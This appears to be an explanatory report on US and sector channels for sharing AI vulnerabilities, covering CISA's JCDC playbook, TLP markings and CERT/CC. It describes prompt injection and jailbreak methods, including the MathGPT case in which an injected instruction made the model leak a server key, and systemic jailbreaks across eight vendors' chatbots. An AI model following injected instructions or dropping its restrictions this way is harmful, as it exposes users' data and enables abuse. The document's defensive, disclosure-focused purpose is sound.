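# Government and sector channels for sharing AI vulnerability information

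## What is an AI flaw, and what does a sharing channel do with it?

AI vulnerability sharing means passing reports of weaknesses in AI systems to people who can repair or defend those systems. A security researcher, a customer, a rival company or another AI model may find the weakness. Vendors usually run their own reporting addresses. Public bodies and industry groups run other channels, which matter most when a vendor does not answer or when many companies' products share the same weakness. Most of these channels began with ordinary software, and their operators are still working out how to handle AI.

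An AI flaw is a weakness in an AI model, or in a product that uses one, that someone can exploit to cause harm or defeat a control. Some AI flaws are plain programming errors. Others are model-level flaws, which lie in behaviour the model learned during training and cannot be traced to a faulty line of code.

### Flaws, incidents and attacks

Security professionals call an exploitable weakness a vulnerability. According to *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), US law defines the term broadly to cover any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help bring about "the defeat of a security control". An incident is an event that actually harms a system or puts it in imminent danger. The difference matters legally. For example, the EU's reporting duties apply to incidents and to flaws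 that attackers are already exploiting, while flaws that nobody has used yet are mostly shared through voluntary channels.

Academic usage is looser. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys reporting systems and proposes a new one, defines a flaw as any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This includes harm that involves no attacker, which many security desks would turn away.

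Four types of attack recur in reports about AI, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines each in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A jailbreak is a prompt that lets a user get around the restrictions on a model's output, such as its refusal to help with something dangerous. Prompt injection exploits the way an application joins untrusted text and trusted instructions into a single prompt. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in an email, web page or document that the model later reads. In data poisoning, an attacker controls part of the training data and so changes what the model learns. A backdoor makes a model behave as the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular trigger. NIST's example is a small square of white pixels that makes an image classifier return the attacker's label.

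### Four example flaws

The channels differ most in which flaws they accept, and four invented cases bring out the differences.

- Flaw A is a code-execution bug in software that runs models. A company uses an open-source server program to host a model, and anyone who sends the server a malformed request can run commands on the company's machine. The program has maintainers, a release number and source code that they can correct.
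- Flaw B is a prompt injection that makes a company's assistant leak data. The assistant reads incoming email and can look up customer records. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant posts the records to an outside address. Responsibility falls between the company, the vendor of the assistant and the developer of the model underneath.
- Flaw C is a jailbreak that works on several developers' models. A researcher finds a pattern of wording that gets prohibited instructions out of chatbots from competing companies. Nobody's code contains an error.
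- Flaw D is a bug in ordinary software that an AI found. A model reads the source code of a widely used file-compression library and spots a memory error. The library contains no AI.

Flaws A, B and C are AI flaws, and C is entirely in the model. Flaw B comes partly from the model, which cannot reliably separate its owner's instructions from an attacker's, and partly from the product's design, which gives the model access to customer records. Flaw D is not an AI flaw, but channels with "AI" in their name may well receive it.

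### The life of a report

The process works most smoothly for Flaw A. The researcher who found it would normally write to the maintainers. If they do not answer, she can report it on VINCE, the web platform CISA recommends for this. CISA sponsors VINCE, and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs it. She can stay anonymous by using an email address that does not identify her, but anonymity limits how much she can take part in discussing the case.

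Next, someone validates the report by sending the malformed request to the affected release, checking that the commands run, and judging how much damage an attacker could do. The coordinator also looks for duplicates, because two people often find the same bug within weeks of each other and the maintainers need only one ticket. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a unique public number for one vulnerability, so that vendors, scanning tools and government advisories can all refer to the same bug.

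The coordinator then routes the report to whoever can fix the problem. For flaw A, that means the maintainers and any vendor that ships the server inside its own product. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes the organisation's help as meant for cases that go "off the rails", such as when a flaw affects several vendors and only some reply. While the vendors prepare a patch, the coordinator may warn a limited group of defenders. Finally, CISA issues a CVE record and a public advisory once users have had time to apply the fix. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) sets out a similar process of triage, analysis, enrichment and publication for information that its partner companies share about AI.

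In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed time. The deadline is a compromise, because publishing immediately would help attackers exploit the flaw before a patch exists, while never publishing would leave users uninformed and the vendor under no pressure. CISA's deadline is fairly short. If a vendor does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable timetable, the agency may publish as early as 45 days after its first attempt at contact, whether or not a patch exists.

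A finder might also worry that a government will keep the flaw she reports secret and use it for its own hacking. US agencies use the Vulnerability Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. According to CISA's page, that process does not cover vulnerabilities reported to the agency through coordinated disclosure.

### How far a warning may travel

During the restricted stage, senders usually mark their warnings under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels for how far recipients may share information. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the protocol, and CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains the current version. The protocol has four main markings and a stricter variant of one of them, amber.

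| Marking | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals in the original exchange |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider community (by default, cybersecurity defenders), but no public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

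A warning about flaw A might go to the maintainers marked red, to defenders marked amber with a temporary workaround, and to the public marked clear on the day of the patch.

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a member organisation through which firms in one sector exchange warnings. If a sender gives an ISAC an amber notice, the ISAC's management may pass it to the members. A member firm that receives an amber notice directly may share it with another firm only if that firm is its client and needs to know. If a notice is amber-strict, even the ISAC's management must ask the sender before passing it to members.

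CISA also bars an organisation from forwarding amber information without permission to outside suppliers such as its payment processor or website host. By the same reasoning, a company that received an amber warning about flaw B could not forward it to the developer whose model it rents, even though the developer may be the only one able to change the model. The protocol was written before this problem arose, but a sender can solve it by adding a caveat that names the developer as a permitted recipient.

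TLP is not legally binding. It does not override freedom-of-information law or provide the protection that companies get under the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

### Why model-level flaws strain the process

Every step above treats a flaw as either present or absent in a particular release, but at validation this doesn't hold for Flaw C. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the jailbreak may succeed on most attempts with one model and on one attempt in fifty with another. Reproducing the flaw therefore means measuring how often the jailbreak succeeds, and the coordinator has to decide what rate is high enough to confirm it.

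The measurement also depends on settings that reporters rarely record. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most of the twelve reporting systems in the paper's survey collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to free text. The forms range from 7 fields for OpenAI's at the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI.

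Version numbers also cause trouble when a flaw is fixed. The advisory for flaw A can recommend that users install the next release. But a developer that hosts its own model can change the weights, the standing instructions or the output filter overnight without announcing a new version, and its customers have nothing to install. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may publish a corrected model but cannot recall the copies that people already have, so a backdoor could remain in those copies for years after it is discovered.

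Prompt injection may have no complete fix. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model receives both as one stream of text. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls such systems "inherently confusable" and treats the danger as a residual risk that no product can remove. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the agency as saying that the attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. The owner of flaw B can still limit the damage, for example by stopping the assistant from sending anything to outside addresses. The model could still confuse data with commands, so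 the eventual advisory would describe a precaution rather than a complete fix.

Older research gives some reason to expect the same of other model-level flaws. NIST describes how Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences against evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters an input slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Retraining on such inputs helps, but it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on normal ones. These results are for classifiers and apply to chatbots only by analogy.

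One model-level flaw can also reach many developers in two ways. Products inherit weaknesses from the models they are built on, and according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a single flaw may repeat across dozens of products and services. Attacks can also transfer between models that different companies trained separately. NIST attributes transfer in classifiers partly to different models learning overlapping decision boundaries. Inherited flaws are easier for a coordinator to handle, since a list of customers would show whom to notify. No such list exists for flaw C, so somebody has to test each developer's model.

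At present, that somebody is usually whoever found the flaw. Longpre and colleagues report that 8 of the 12 systems coordinate with other organisations, but they found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. A security desk may also decline the report. Google's vulnerability programme, for example, sends content violations to a separate channel. If a jailbreak produces child sexual abuse material, holding the evidence can be a crime, but almost none of the forms warned reporters of this.

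Researchers disagree about how much of the software disclosure process can be kept for AI. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, argued that algorithmic flaws pose distinct challenges and that AI had only ad hoc reporting, while software security had a settled disclosure system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centres that let recipients subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with one of its models. Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute would rather adapt the existing process. She told Carnegie Mellon University that CERT/CC can issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes for AI flaws that arrive through FLARE-AI, an online form that sends one report to several recipients.

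Her approach fits flaw A as it is and could handle much of flaw B, but it is unproven for flaw C. FLARE-AI would spare the finder from filling in a form for each developer, but it cannot define what counts as a fix for a developer. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates and triage to future research.

### Three meanings of "AI vulnerability"

Official language often doesn't distinguish between flaws in AI systems, flaws that AI finds, and attacks that people carry out with AI. Carnegie Mellon's account of recent US federal initiatives includes the phrase "AI vulnerability discovery, validation and remediation", which could refer to finding weaknesses in AI models or using AI models to find weaknesses in other systems.

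The three call for different work. A report of flaw D goes to the compression library's maintainers like any other bug report, but AI produces such reports faster and in greater numbers, which may overwhelm the people who check for duplicates. An attack carried out with AI, such as a fraud campaign whose emails a chatbot wrote, may involve no new flaw. Defenders then share the attackers' network addresses and methods, because there is no software to patch. Only flaws in AI systems raise the problems of probabilistic behaviour and partial fixes.

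A single case can involve an AI flaw, a software flaw and an attack. A criminal could use a jailbreak to get round a model's refusals, have the model find a bug in a software library, and break into a company through that bug. The jailbreak, the bug and the break-in would then belong in three separate reports, perhaps to three different bodies.

### The channels

- CISA's playbook, and the partnership with companies behind it: voluntary.
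- The CERT Coordination Center: voluntary.
- Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse: voluntary.
- Sector sharing centers, including the financial sector's: voluntary, and mostly for members.
- The EU Vulnerability Database: a public catalogue, with no duty to report of its own.
- The EU's Single Reporting Platform: compulsory for manufacturers when attackers exploit a flaw in their product or a severe incident affects its security. The EU AI Act separately obliges some AI providers to report serious incidents.
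- Government AI institutes in the UK, the US and elsewhere: voluntary, by agreement with developers.
- National schemes in Asia: compulsory for makers of network products in China, voluntary in Japan.

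## How does the US playbook tell companies to share AI flaws?

The main US government advice on sharing AI flaws is the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published on 14 January 2025 for companies that develop, supply or use AI. It sets out what a company should send the agency, how to send it, and what the agency may do next. The playbook is voluntary and changes no existing legal duty.

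The playbook belongs to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership between CISA, companies, other agencies and foreign governments that began in 2021. Its members plan for future threats, study attacks in progress and publish advice for defenders. Joining is voluntary, and according to CISA's *JCDC FAQs*, it doesn't affect whether a company wins federal contracts. Companies that aren't members can also send JCDC information about AI flaws.

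### The exercises behind it

The playbook came out of two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented emergency. Microsoft hosted one in June 2024. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the other that September, with a scenario set in the financial sector. JCDC.AI, a planning group within JCDC, ran both. CISA says the group's purpose is to build a working community of AI providers, AI security vendors and operators of critical infrastructure.

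The first exercise simulated an attack on a system that used AI, and participants worked out who would share information with whom. In the second, AI companies and infrastructure operators tried out a draft of the playbook. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims of both exercises, including finding weaknesses in companies' response plans and learning what information government and industry needed from each other.

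About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises, and 21 companies contributed to the final text. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases the JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook and Fact Sheet* (2025), a notice from the water sector's sharing center, lists Google, IBM and Microsoft among the contributors, along with the FBI and the National Security Agency's AI Security Center. Companies that sell security products were prominent. Of the five firms that CISA quoted in its press release, only Stability AI is mainly a model developer.

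During the exercises, CISA's working title was "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook". CISA dropped the word "incident", but most of the information it requests in the finished playbook still describes an attack that has already happened. The playbook also covers flaws that nobody has exploited.

### What counts as an AI incident

The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. The definition also covers harm to information stored on the system and to other systems that the AI enables or creates. For example, someone might read data they shouldn't have access to, alter it, or stop the system from working.

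Flaw B (the prompt injection that makes a company's assistant leak data) becomes an incident as soon as an attacker extracts a customer's record. Flaw C (the jailbreak that works on several developers' models) is harder to classify, because a chatbot that gives a user prohibited instructions has not leaked stored data and is still running. The finder could argue that the user has compromised the system's integrity by defeating one of its controls, but the definition leaves this unclear.

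### Three ways to send a report

JCDC members ordinarily share information by email. They should fill in as much of a checklist as possible, add a TLP marking and send it to JCDC. CISA accepts incomplete reports, and organisations outside JCDC may write to the same address. CISA asks members to share "early and often" because the complexity of AI systems makes it hard to find the root cause of a problem. The checklist therefore includes a question about how confident the sender is, so a company can make clear that it only suspects a problem.

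CISA also has a web form for reporting incidents over an encrypted connection. JCDC members that use it should email their JCDC contact too, presumably so that the report isn't overlooked in a general queue.

The "Report a Vulnerability" link on CISA's disclosure page is for reporting flaws in products. It leads into the coordinated disclosure process, which runs on VINCE. CISA asks senders to use this link for any proof of concept (a working demonstration of an attack) that is not already public, because it is sensitive.

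That instruction is hard to apply to some AI flaws. The proof of concept for flaw A (the code-execution bug in software that runs models) is a malformed request or a short program, which a security team would recognise as dangerous. For flaw C, it is a paragraph of ordinary text. The checklist that members send by email includes the adversarial prompt and the model's response, and CISA does not say whether an unpublished prompt should go through the link instead. A cautious finder would describe the jailbreak by email and send the prompt itself through the link.

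A company can also ask JCDC to pass its information on without naming the source. This matters most to the company in flaw B, because it would be admitting that its own assistant can expose customer records. CISA separately lists anonymising data among the steps it takes when analysing a report.

### What the checklists ask for

The playbook has one checklist for routine periods and another for a particular incident or flaw. The routine checklist covers malicious activity, trends, assessments and publications that a partner has not yet released. For example, a model developer could send JCDC a draft report on a criminal group's misuse of its chatbot, so other developers could look for the group before publication.

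The checklist for an incident or flaw is much longer, with nine headings. The table separates the details a security team would record for any attack from those specific to AI.

| Heading | What any attack report might include | What is specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Whether it is an incident, an attempt or a flaw; any CVE identifier; source and confidence | None |
| First detection | The way in; network addresses, file fingerprints and times | None |
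| System and network vulnerabilities | Flaws under attack, flaws a member considers critical, public proofs of concept | None |
| Affected AI systems | Underlying software, configuration, libraries and programming interfaces | Model name, version, task, architecture, source and lifecycle phase; training data; developer; any agent or copilot platform |
| Affected users | Number, sector and location of victims; data lost; severity | Outside systems the model could reach directly |
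| Broader impacts | Spread through the network, stolen data, effects on operations and suppliers | Origin of the data, where relevant |
| Mitigations | Status and type of response | Rolling back or updating a model |
| Attacker | Identity, methods and tools | Type of adversarial AI attack; matching MITRE ATLAS technique |
| Technical data | Overlap with known malware, changes to files and system settings | Adversarial prompt and the response that shows it worked |

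Some of the AI fields would help a developer a great deal. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need details such as the model's version. The list of outside systems the model could reach matters for flaw B because those systems determine how much an attacker could steal. An ATLAS technique gives the attack a standard name, so two companies that describe the same method differently can tell it is the same.

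However, the checklist has no field for how often an attack succeeds. A sender can include one prompt with one bad response, which would not be enough to confirm flaw C. The checklist also has no place to list the other developers' models on which the finder tried the prompt, which CISA would need to know to decide whom to warn. It also lacks fields for whether the finder has contacted the developer and when she plans to publish, both basic to coordinated disclosure. Senders could add these details in free text, but they will do so in different ways.

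### What CISA does with a report

CISA triages incoming reports, combines each one with related information and checks its accuracy. It then enriches the report by adding context the sender did not have. For instance, an address used to attack one company's AI server might also appear in three other companies' reports or in an earlier advisory about a known group. CISA also removes identifying details. It may then publish the result or send it to a smaller audience, which can include industry, federal, state and local agencies, and foreign partners, as the TLP marking allows.

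When a case needs more than a warning, CISA may take further measures, separately or together, which it calls "enhanced coordination". It can notify victims, share ways to detect the attack, offer its own services, and work with others against the servers the attackers use. The order varies from case to case because several organisations may be doing these things at once.

If criminals were exploiting flaw A, most of these measures would be useful. CISA could send defenders a rule that detects the malformed request, phone organisations with exposed servers, and ask hosting companies to cut off the attackers' machines. With flaw C, there might be no attacking server to shut down and no victim to phone, so the one obviously useful step would be to tell every affected developer. CISA's list of actions includes sharing information for prevention, which is broad enough to cover this, but the list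 has no separate procedure for a flaw that several competing developers must each repair.

The playbook sets no deadline for any of this and does not guarantee that the sender will hear what CISA found or whether anyone acted. A finder who uses the "Report a Vulnerability" link comes under CISA's disclosure policy, which allows publication after 45 days, but a company that sends an email has no comparable timetable.

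This could discourage companies from reporting again. A former Homeland Security and Cyber Command official argued in CyberScoop's *CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration* that the playbook depends on trust. Legal protection is part of that trust, but the 2015 sharing act covers AI information only if it qualifies as a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure.

### The MathGPT example

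To show how the checklist works, CISA filled it in for a real case involving MathGPT, a public web application that answered math questions using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. Language models of that period were poor at exact arithmetic, so the application had GPT-3 write a short Python program for each question, ran the program on its own server and displayed the answer.

In January 2023 a researcher tested whether he could override MathGPT's instructions. He first told the model to ignore what it had been asked and do something harmless instead, and it complied. He then had it write code that displayed the server's environment variables, the settings that a program reads when it starts. These included the secret key MathGPT used to access and pay for GPT-3. Another request made the model write a program that never finished, which caused the application to hang.

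The researcher reported this to the teams behind MathGPT and Streamlit, the software on which it ran. They filtered certain prompts and replaced the key. Sorted under the checklist's headings, the main facts of the case are these:

| Heading | The MathGPT case |
|---|---|
| Description | A flaw that a researcher confirmed by exploiting it |
| First detection | Hand-written prompts sent through the public website |
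| Affected AI systems | GPT-3, reached through OpenAI's interface, inside a Streamlit application |
| Broader impacts | Exposed settings and key; possible loss of the paid usage budget; an application that stopped responding |
| Mitigations | Prompt filters and a new key |
| Attacker | A researcher without malicious intent; prompt injection leading to code execution |
| Technical data | The prompts, the code they produced and the output |

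The useful information for defenders here is that the application ran whatever code the model wrote, on a machine that held a secret. They would not have learned much from a CVE identifier. Other companies with the same design could look for this flaw in their own products, even if they used a different model. Replacing the key made the stolen one useless, but the mitigations were incomplete because filtering some prompts leaves others, which fits NCSC's view that prompt injection is a residual risk.

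The playbook has two further cases. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to the public Python index under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models. For about five days, people who installed PyTorch's test version on Linux could receive the attacker's package, which collected sensitive information from their machines. PyTorch's maintainers announced the attack and renamed the component. In the other case, from 2020, a researcher found that anybody could register an account on a server that held the private source code of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company. The code contained keys to cloud storage where Clearview kept about 70,000 videos.

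The PyTorch and Clearview cases are ordinary security failures at organisations that make AI. PyTorch suffered a software supply-chain attack, as many other libraries have, and Clearview had a badly configured login. The model's behaviour mattered only in the MathGPT case, and even there the damage came from the application's design. The playbook has no worked example of a flaw like C. All three cases predate the playbook, so they show what a report would contain but not whether companies and CISA have used one to fix a flaw.

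### What the playbook leaves out

CISA excludes AI safety, fairness and ethics from the playbook. It uses "AI safety" to mean risks to human life, health, property or the environment. It tells companies to handle threats to life and health through their own procedures, and does not name another government body that would take such reports.

Jailbreaks are hard to classify as security or safety problems. If flaw C gets a chatbot to write malware, that looks like a cybersecurity matter that JCDC's members would want to know about. If the same wording gets it to explain how to make a poison, the danger is to human life and the report appears to be out of scope, even though the developer would have to repair the same weakness. A finder who wants CISA to consider the report would do better to describe the control that failed than the chatbot's most harmful output.

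The playbook excludes fairness problems, such as a model that gives worse loan advice to one ethnic group. If an attacker caused the difference by poisoning the training data, the case would be partly a security matter and the checklist's training-data field would be relevant. However, the sender would have to show that somebody had tampered with the data.

### Where the four flaws would go

Flaw A has the clearest route, the "Report a Vulnerability" link, because the finder has an unpublished proof of concept and somebody can patch the product. If attackers were already using the flaw, a company that noticed them would also email JCDC the attackers' addresses and the time of the attack, or fill in the incident form. The AI fields add little here beyond the name of the software that runs the model.

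The route for flaw B depends on whether anyone has used it to steal data. If so, the company has an incident and could report the number of customers affected, the hidden instructions and the outside address that received the records. These details are immediately useful to other companies, because the attacker may send them the same email. If a researcher found the weakness before anyone used it, the link would be more suitable. In either case, the sender should name the assistant's vendor and the developer of the underlying model, and choose a TLP marking that lets CISA contact both.

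The finder of flaw C could email JCDC, but she has less reason to expect a result. CISA could judge the matter out of scope, and the checklist doesn't cover how reliable the jailbreak is or which models it affects, so CISA would have those details only if she added them. JCDC's advantage is that several model developers already belong to the group that shaped the playbook, so CISA has people to call, though it is uncertain whether it would call them about a jailbreak.

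Flaw D, the compression library bug that an AI found, is an ordinary vulnerability and should be reported through the ordinary link. The AI fields do not apply because no AI system is affected. The playbook has no advice on how to check or rank such reports if a model produces hundreds of them in a week.

### What became of JCDC after 2025

CISA published the playbook six days before the change of administration and has shrunk considerably since. Hundreds of employees had already left by May 2025, when Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025) reported a plan to cut the agency from about 3,732 funded positions to 2,649. In June, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, said in Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) that the departures were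 badly organised and that the agency had lost a disproportionate number of senior executives.

JCDC suffered a more direct loss in July 2025, when its contract with the technology firm ICF expired because the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, had not renewed it in time. Three unnamed people told Cybersecurity Dive about the lapse, and one of them said JCDC went from more than 100 ICF contractors to 10. JCDC had only a small federal staff, and contractors did much of its daily work, such as writing memos, arranging meetings and keeping in touch with more than 100 federal agencies. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on operations but would not identify them. A one-year extension was awaiting approval at the time.

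These numbers come from anonymous sources and describe one moment, but they matter because the playbook's process needs people to read the email, check the prompt, compare it with other reports and call the developer. With a tenth of its contractors, JCDC would have struggled to do this quickly for AI flaws on top of its work on Chinese intrusions into US infrastructure.

CISA's other links with partners weakened too. Later layoffs reached its Stakeholder Engagement Division, which handled outreach and foreign relations. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the division had already had to cut off its foreign partners during a government shutdown, but expected JCDC to keep some contact of its own. Another shutdown closed the Department of Homeland Security from 14 February to 30 April 2026. GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities* reports that Homeland Security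 Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress the department had lost about 8% of its workforce through the shutdowns and planned to rebuild parts of CISA.

By contrast, the fiscal 2027 budget request would cut about $29 million from JCDC and the Joint Collaborative Environment, a related CISA programme, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The agency expected to save that amount through more efficient contracts. The request would also eliminate 867 of CISA's 3,732 positions, leaving 2,865. The previous year's request started from the same total, which suggests that Congress had not accepted the first cut in full. Security Management's *White House Budget Proposal Would Spike Spending for Defense* puts the total reduction at $707 million and Cybersecurity Dive puts it at $386 million, probably because they use different baselines. Congress decides the final amount.

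The government has also been building other arrangements for working with industry. On 1 July 2026 the department launched ANCHOR-CI, a set of councils on critical infrastructure. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) notes that there had been no formal framework for such coordination for more than a year. In August, IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026) quoted Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, saying that a flexible source for sharing information between industry and government "needs to be built", although JCDC had existed for five years with much the same purpose.

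### Has anyone updated or used the playbook?

When CISA released the playbook, the agency called it a "living document", and its director, Jen Easterly, promised regular updates. CISA does not appear to have published a revised edition by November 2026. In September 2025, eight months after publication, CISA's web page on the two exercises still described the playbook as something the agency was going to write.

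In July 2026, CISA and partners in the US, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands published separate guidance to help software makers and online services set up their own disclosure programmes. *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Jamison, 2026) describes its advice on policies for submitting, testing and tracking reports about software, hardware and networks. A company that received a report of flaw B could use the guidance to organise its response, but the guidance is general and does not replace the playbook's AI checklist.

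There is just as little evidence that companies use the playbook. WaterISAC sent its members a notice about it within days, but there seems to be no public case in which a company reported an AI flaw through the checklist and CISA acted on it. Unpublished cases may exist, because JCDC's members share much of their information under markings that forbid publication. CISA could still publish a count of AI reports without naming anyone, which would help companies judge whether reporting is worth the effort.

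CISA's latest plans leave the playbook's future open. On 26 October 2026, while still recovering from the workforce cuts, the agency released a four-year strategy (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* lists objectives that include combining the defences of government, industry and foreign partners, but none of those listed mentions AI. In an internal memo on 2 November, acting director Nick Andersen told senior staff to concentrate on dependencies between infrastructure systems, major cyber threats and systemic vulnerabilities (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). Under the strategy, CISA is to begin reviewing its core services within 60 days and present an implementation plan within 180 days, by late April 2027.

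## What happens to an AI flaw reported to the CERT Coordination Center?

Someone who follows CISA's "Report a Vulnerability" link will usually deal with CERT/CC, the team at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) that runs VINCE. CERT/CC takes reports of flaws in any company's products, tries to get them fixed, and then tells the public. Carnegie Mellon dates this work to 1988 and describes CERT/CC as the world's first computer security incident response team.

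The US government pays for much of CERT/CC's work. The SEI is a federally funded research center sponsored by the Department of Defense, and CERT/CC's public notes include the line "Sponsored by CISA". *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022), which sets out a protocol for cases involving many vendors, acknowledges funding from the Department of Homeland Security. CERT/CC's analysts work for a university, so CISA's layoffs don't apply to them, but a smaller CISA budget could still affect their work.

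CERT/CC cannot order a vendor to fix anything, but it has leverage because it will publish a note about the flaw with or without the vendor's cooperation.

### From report to public note

If the maintainers of the server program in flaw A (the code-execution bug in software that runs models) have ignored the finder's emails, she can fill in CERT/CC's reporting form. Longpre and colleagues counted up to 29 fields on the form, 13 of them required, compared with 4 required fields on OpenAI's form at Bugcrowd. One question is whether the finder has already published the flaw or plans to. Coordinators told the researchers that they need this information to decide which cases are urgent, but of the 12 systems surveyed, only CERT/CC and Google's AI programme collect it.

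CERT/CC is one of only three systems in the survey that accept anonymous reports, along with Anthropic's form and the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. According to CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions*, reporters without a VINCE account cannot exchange messages with vendors or follow the case. They can open an account later, but only with the email address they gave on the form, so anonymous reporters should keep that address. CERT/CC credits reporters by name in its notes unless they ask it not to.

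CERT/CC tells reporters and vendors to expect a response within three days. Its analysts then check the report and decide whether to take the case. They can turn down a valid report for reasons including low severity and lack of time. That discretion could matter a good deal for flaw D (the bug in ordinary software that an AI found) if such reports arrive faster than the analysts can check them.

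If CERT/CC accepts flaw A, it contacts the maintainers. It can also bring in vendors that ship the server in their own products. CERT/CC asks each vendor to judge whether the report is accurate, and the vendor needs a VINCE account to read the report and join the discussion. VINCE uses account permissions to keep the report and discussion private, so nobody has to send encrypted email.

VINCE would help with Flaw B (the prompt injection that makes a company's assistant leak data) by letting the company, the assistant's vendor and the model's developer discuss the same report. However, a public note would probably cover only the vendor's product, because the company's decision to give the assistant access to customer records is a local setting.

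CERT/CC works to the same 45-day deadline as CISA. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* counts from the initial report, while its guidance for vendors counts from the first attempt to contact them, which is usually a little later. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw. It may move the date earlier or later if the threat is especially serious or trivial, or if the fix requires a change to an established technical standard. Vendors can also negotiate the date.

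When the disclosure date arrives, CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability note even if a vendor has not replied. The note is a web page that describes the flaw, names the vendors and records what each has told CERT/CC. A vendor that never replied is listed as "Unknown". According to CERT/CC's outline of the process, either the vendor or CERT/CC files the CVE record. The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue, then builds its own entry from that record. The note for flaw A would name the affected releases and the one that fixes them, so a company could check its servers against it in minutes.

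### What the center has learned about AI flaws

The SEI set up a separate AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in August 2023, and it was fully operational by October. It focuses on AI systems used by defence and national security organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) reports on a talk at the RSA security conference in which the team's leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, described its first six months.

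Their main lesson was that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and occur throughout a system, including in the model. One of their examples was code that runs on graphics processors, the chips that power AI models. Some of it can leak memory and expose sensitive information. A coordinator can handle such a leak much like flaw A, because someone maintains the code and can correct it.

The two also told the conference that the complexity of AI systems makes it harder to rank reports and trace a fault to its source, and that tools for finding AI vulnerabilities did not yet exist. They recommended security training designed for AI developers and having testers attack a system throughout its development. McIlvenny estimated that at least 20% of the team's structure would have to change. The talk is more than two years old and chatbots have changed a great deal since, but the SEI still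 holds that software disclosure can extend to AI.

CERT/CC's current documentation takes the same approach. It lists problems that make coordination difficult. The center originally drew up this list for internet-connected devices such as cameras, but later concluded that many of the problems also affect AI and machine learning, so it rewrote the list and tagged each problem with the types of system it affects most.

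McIlvenny more recently told Carnegie Mellon University that many AI flaws have probably gone unreported, and that people who do report one often write to a single vendor without checking whether others share the weakness. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers knew less about CERT/CC and CISA than software security specialists did. CERT/CC therefore probably receives a skewed sample of flaws, with more like A than like C.

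### A jailbreak that affected eight companies

CERT/CC has nevertheless published notes about model-level flaws. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), released in January, describes a jailbreak of one OpenAI model. In April 2025, CERT/CC published a note on a case that closely resembles flaw C (the jailbreak that works on several developers' models).

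CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) credits David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle with one jailbreak each. Both methods steer a conversation until the chatbot stops applying its restrictions, and both worked on different companies' chatbots with almost identical wording. Kuzsmar's affected services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, X, Meta and Mistral AI, and Liddle's affected all of these except Meta's. An attacker could use either to get help with subjects such as weapons, phishing emails and malware.

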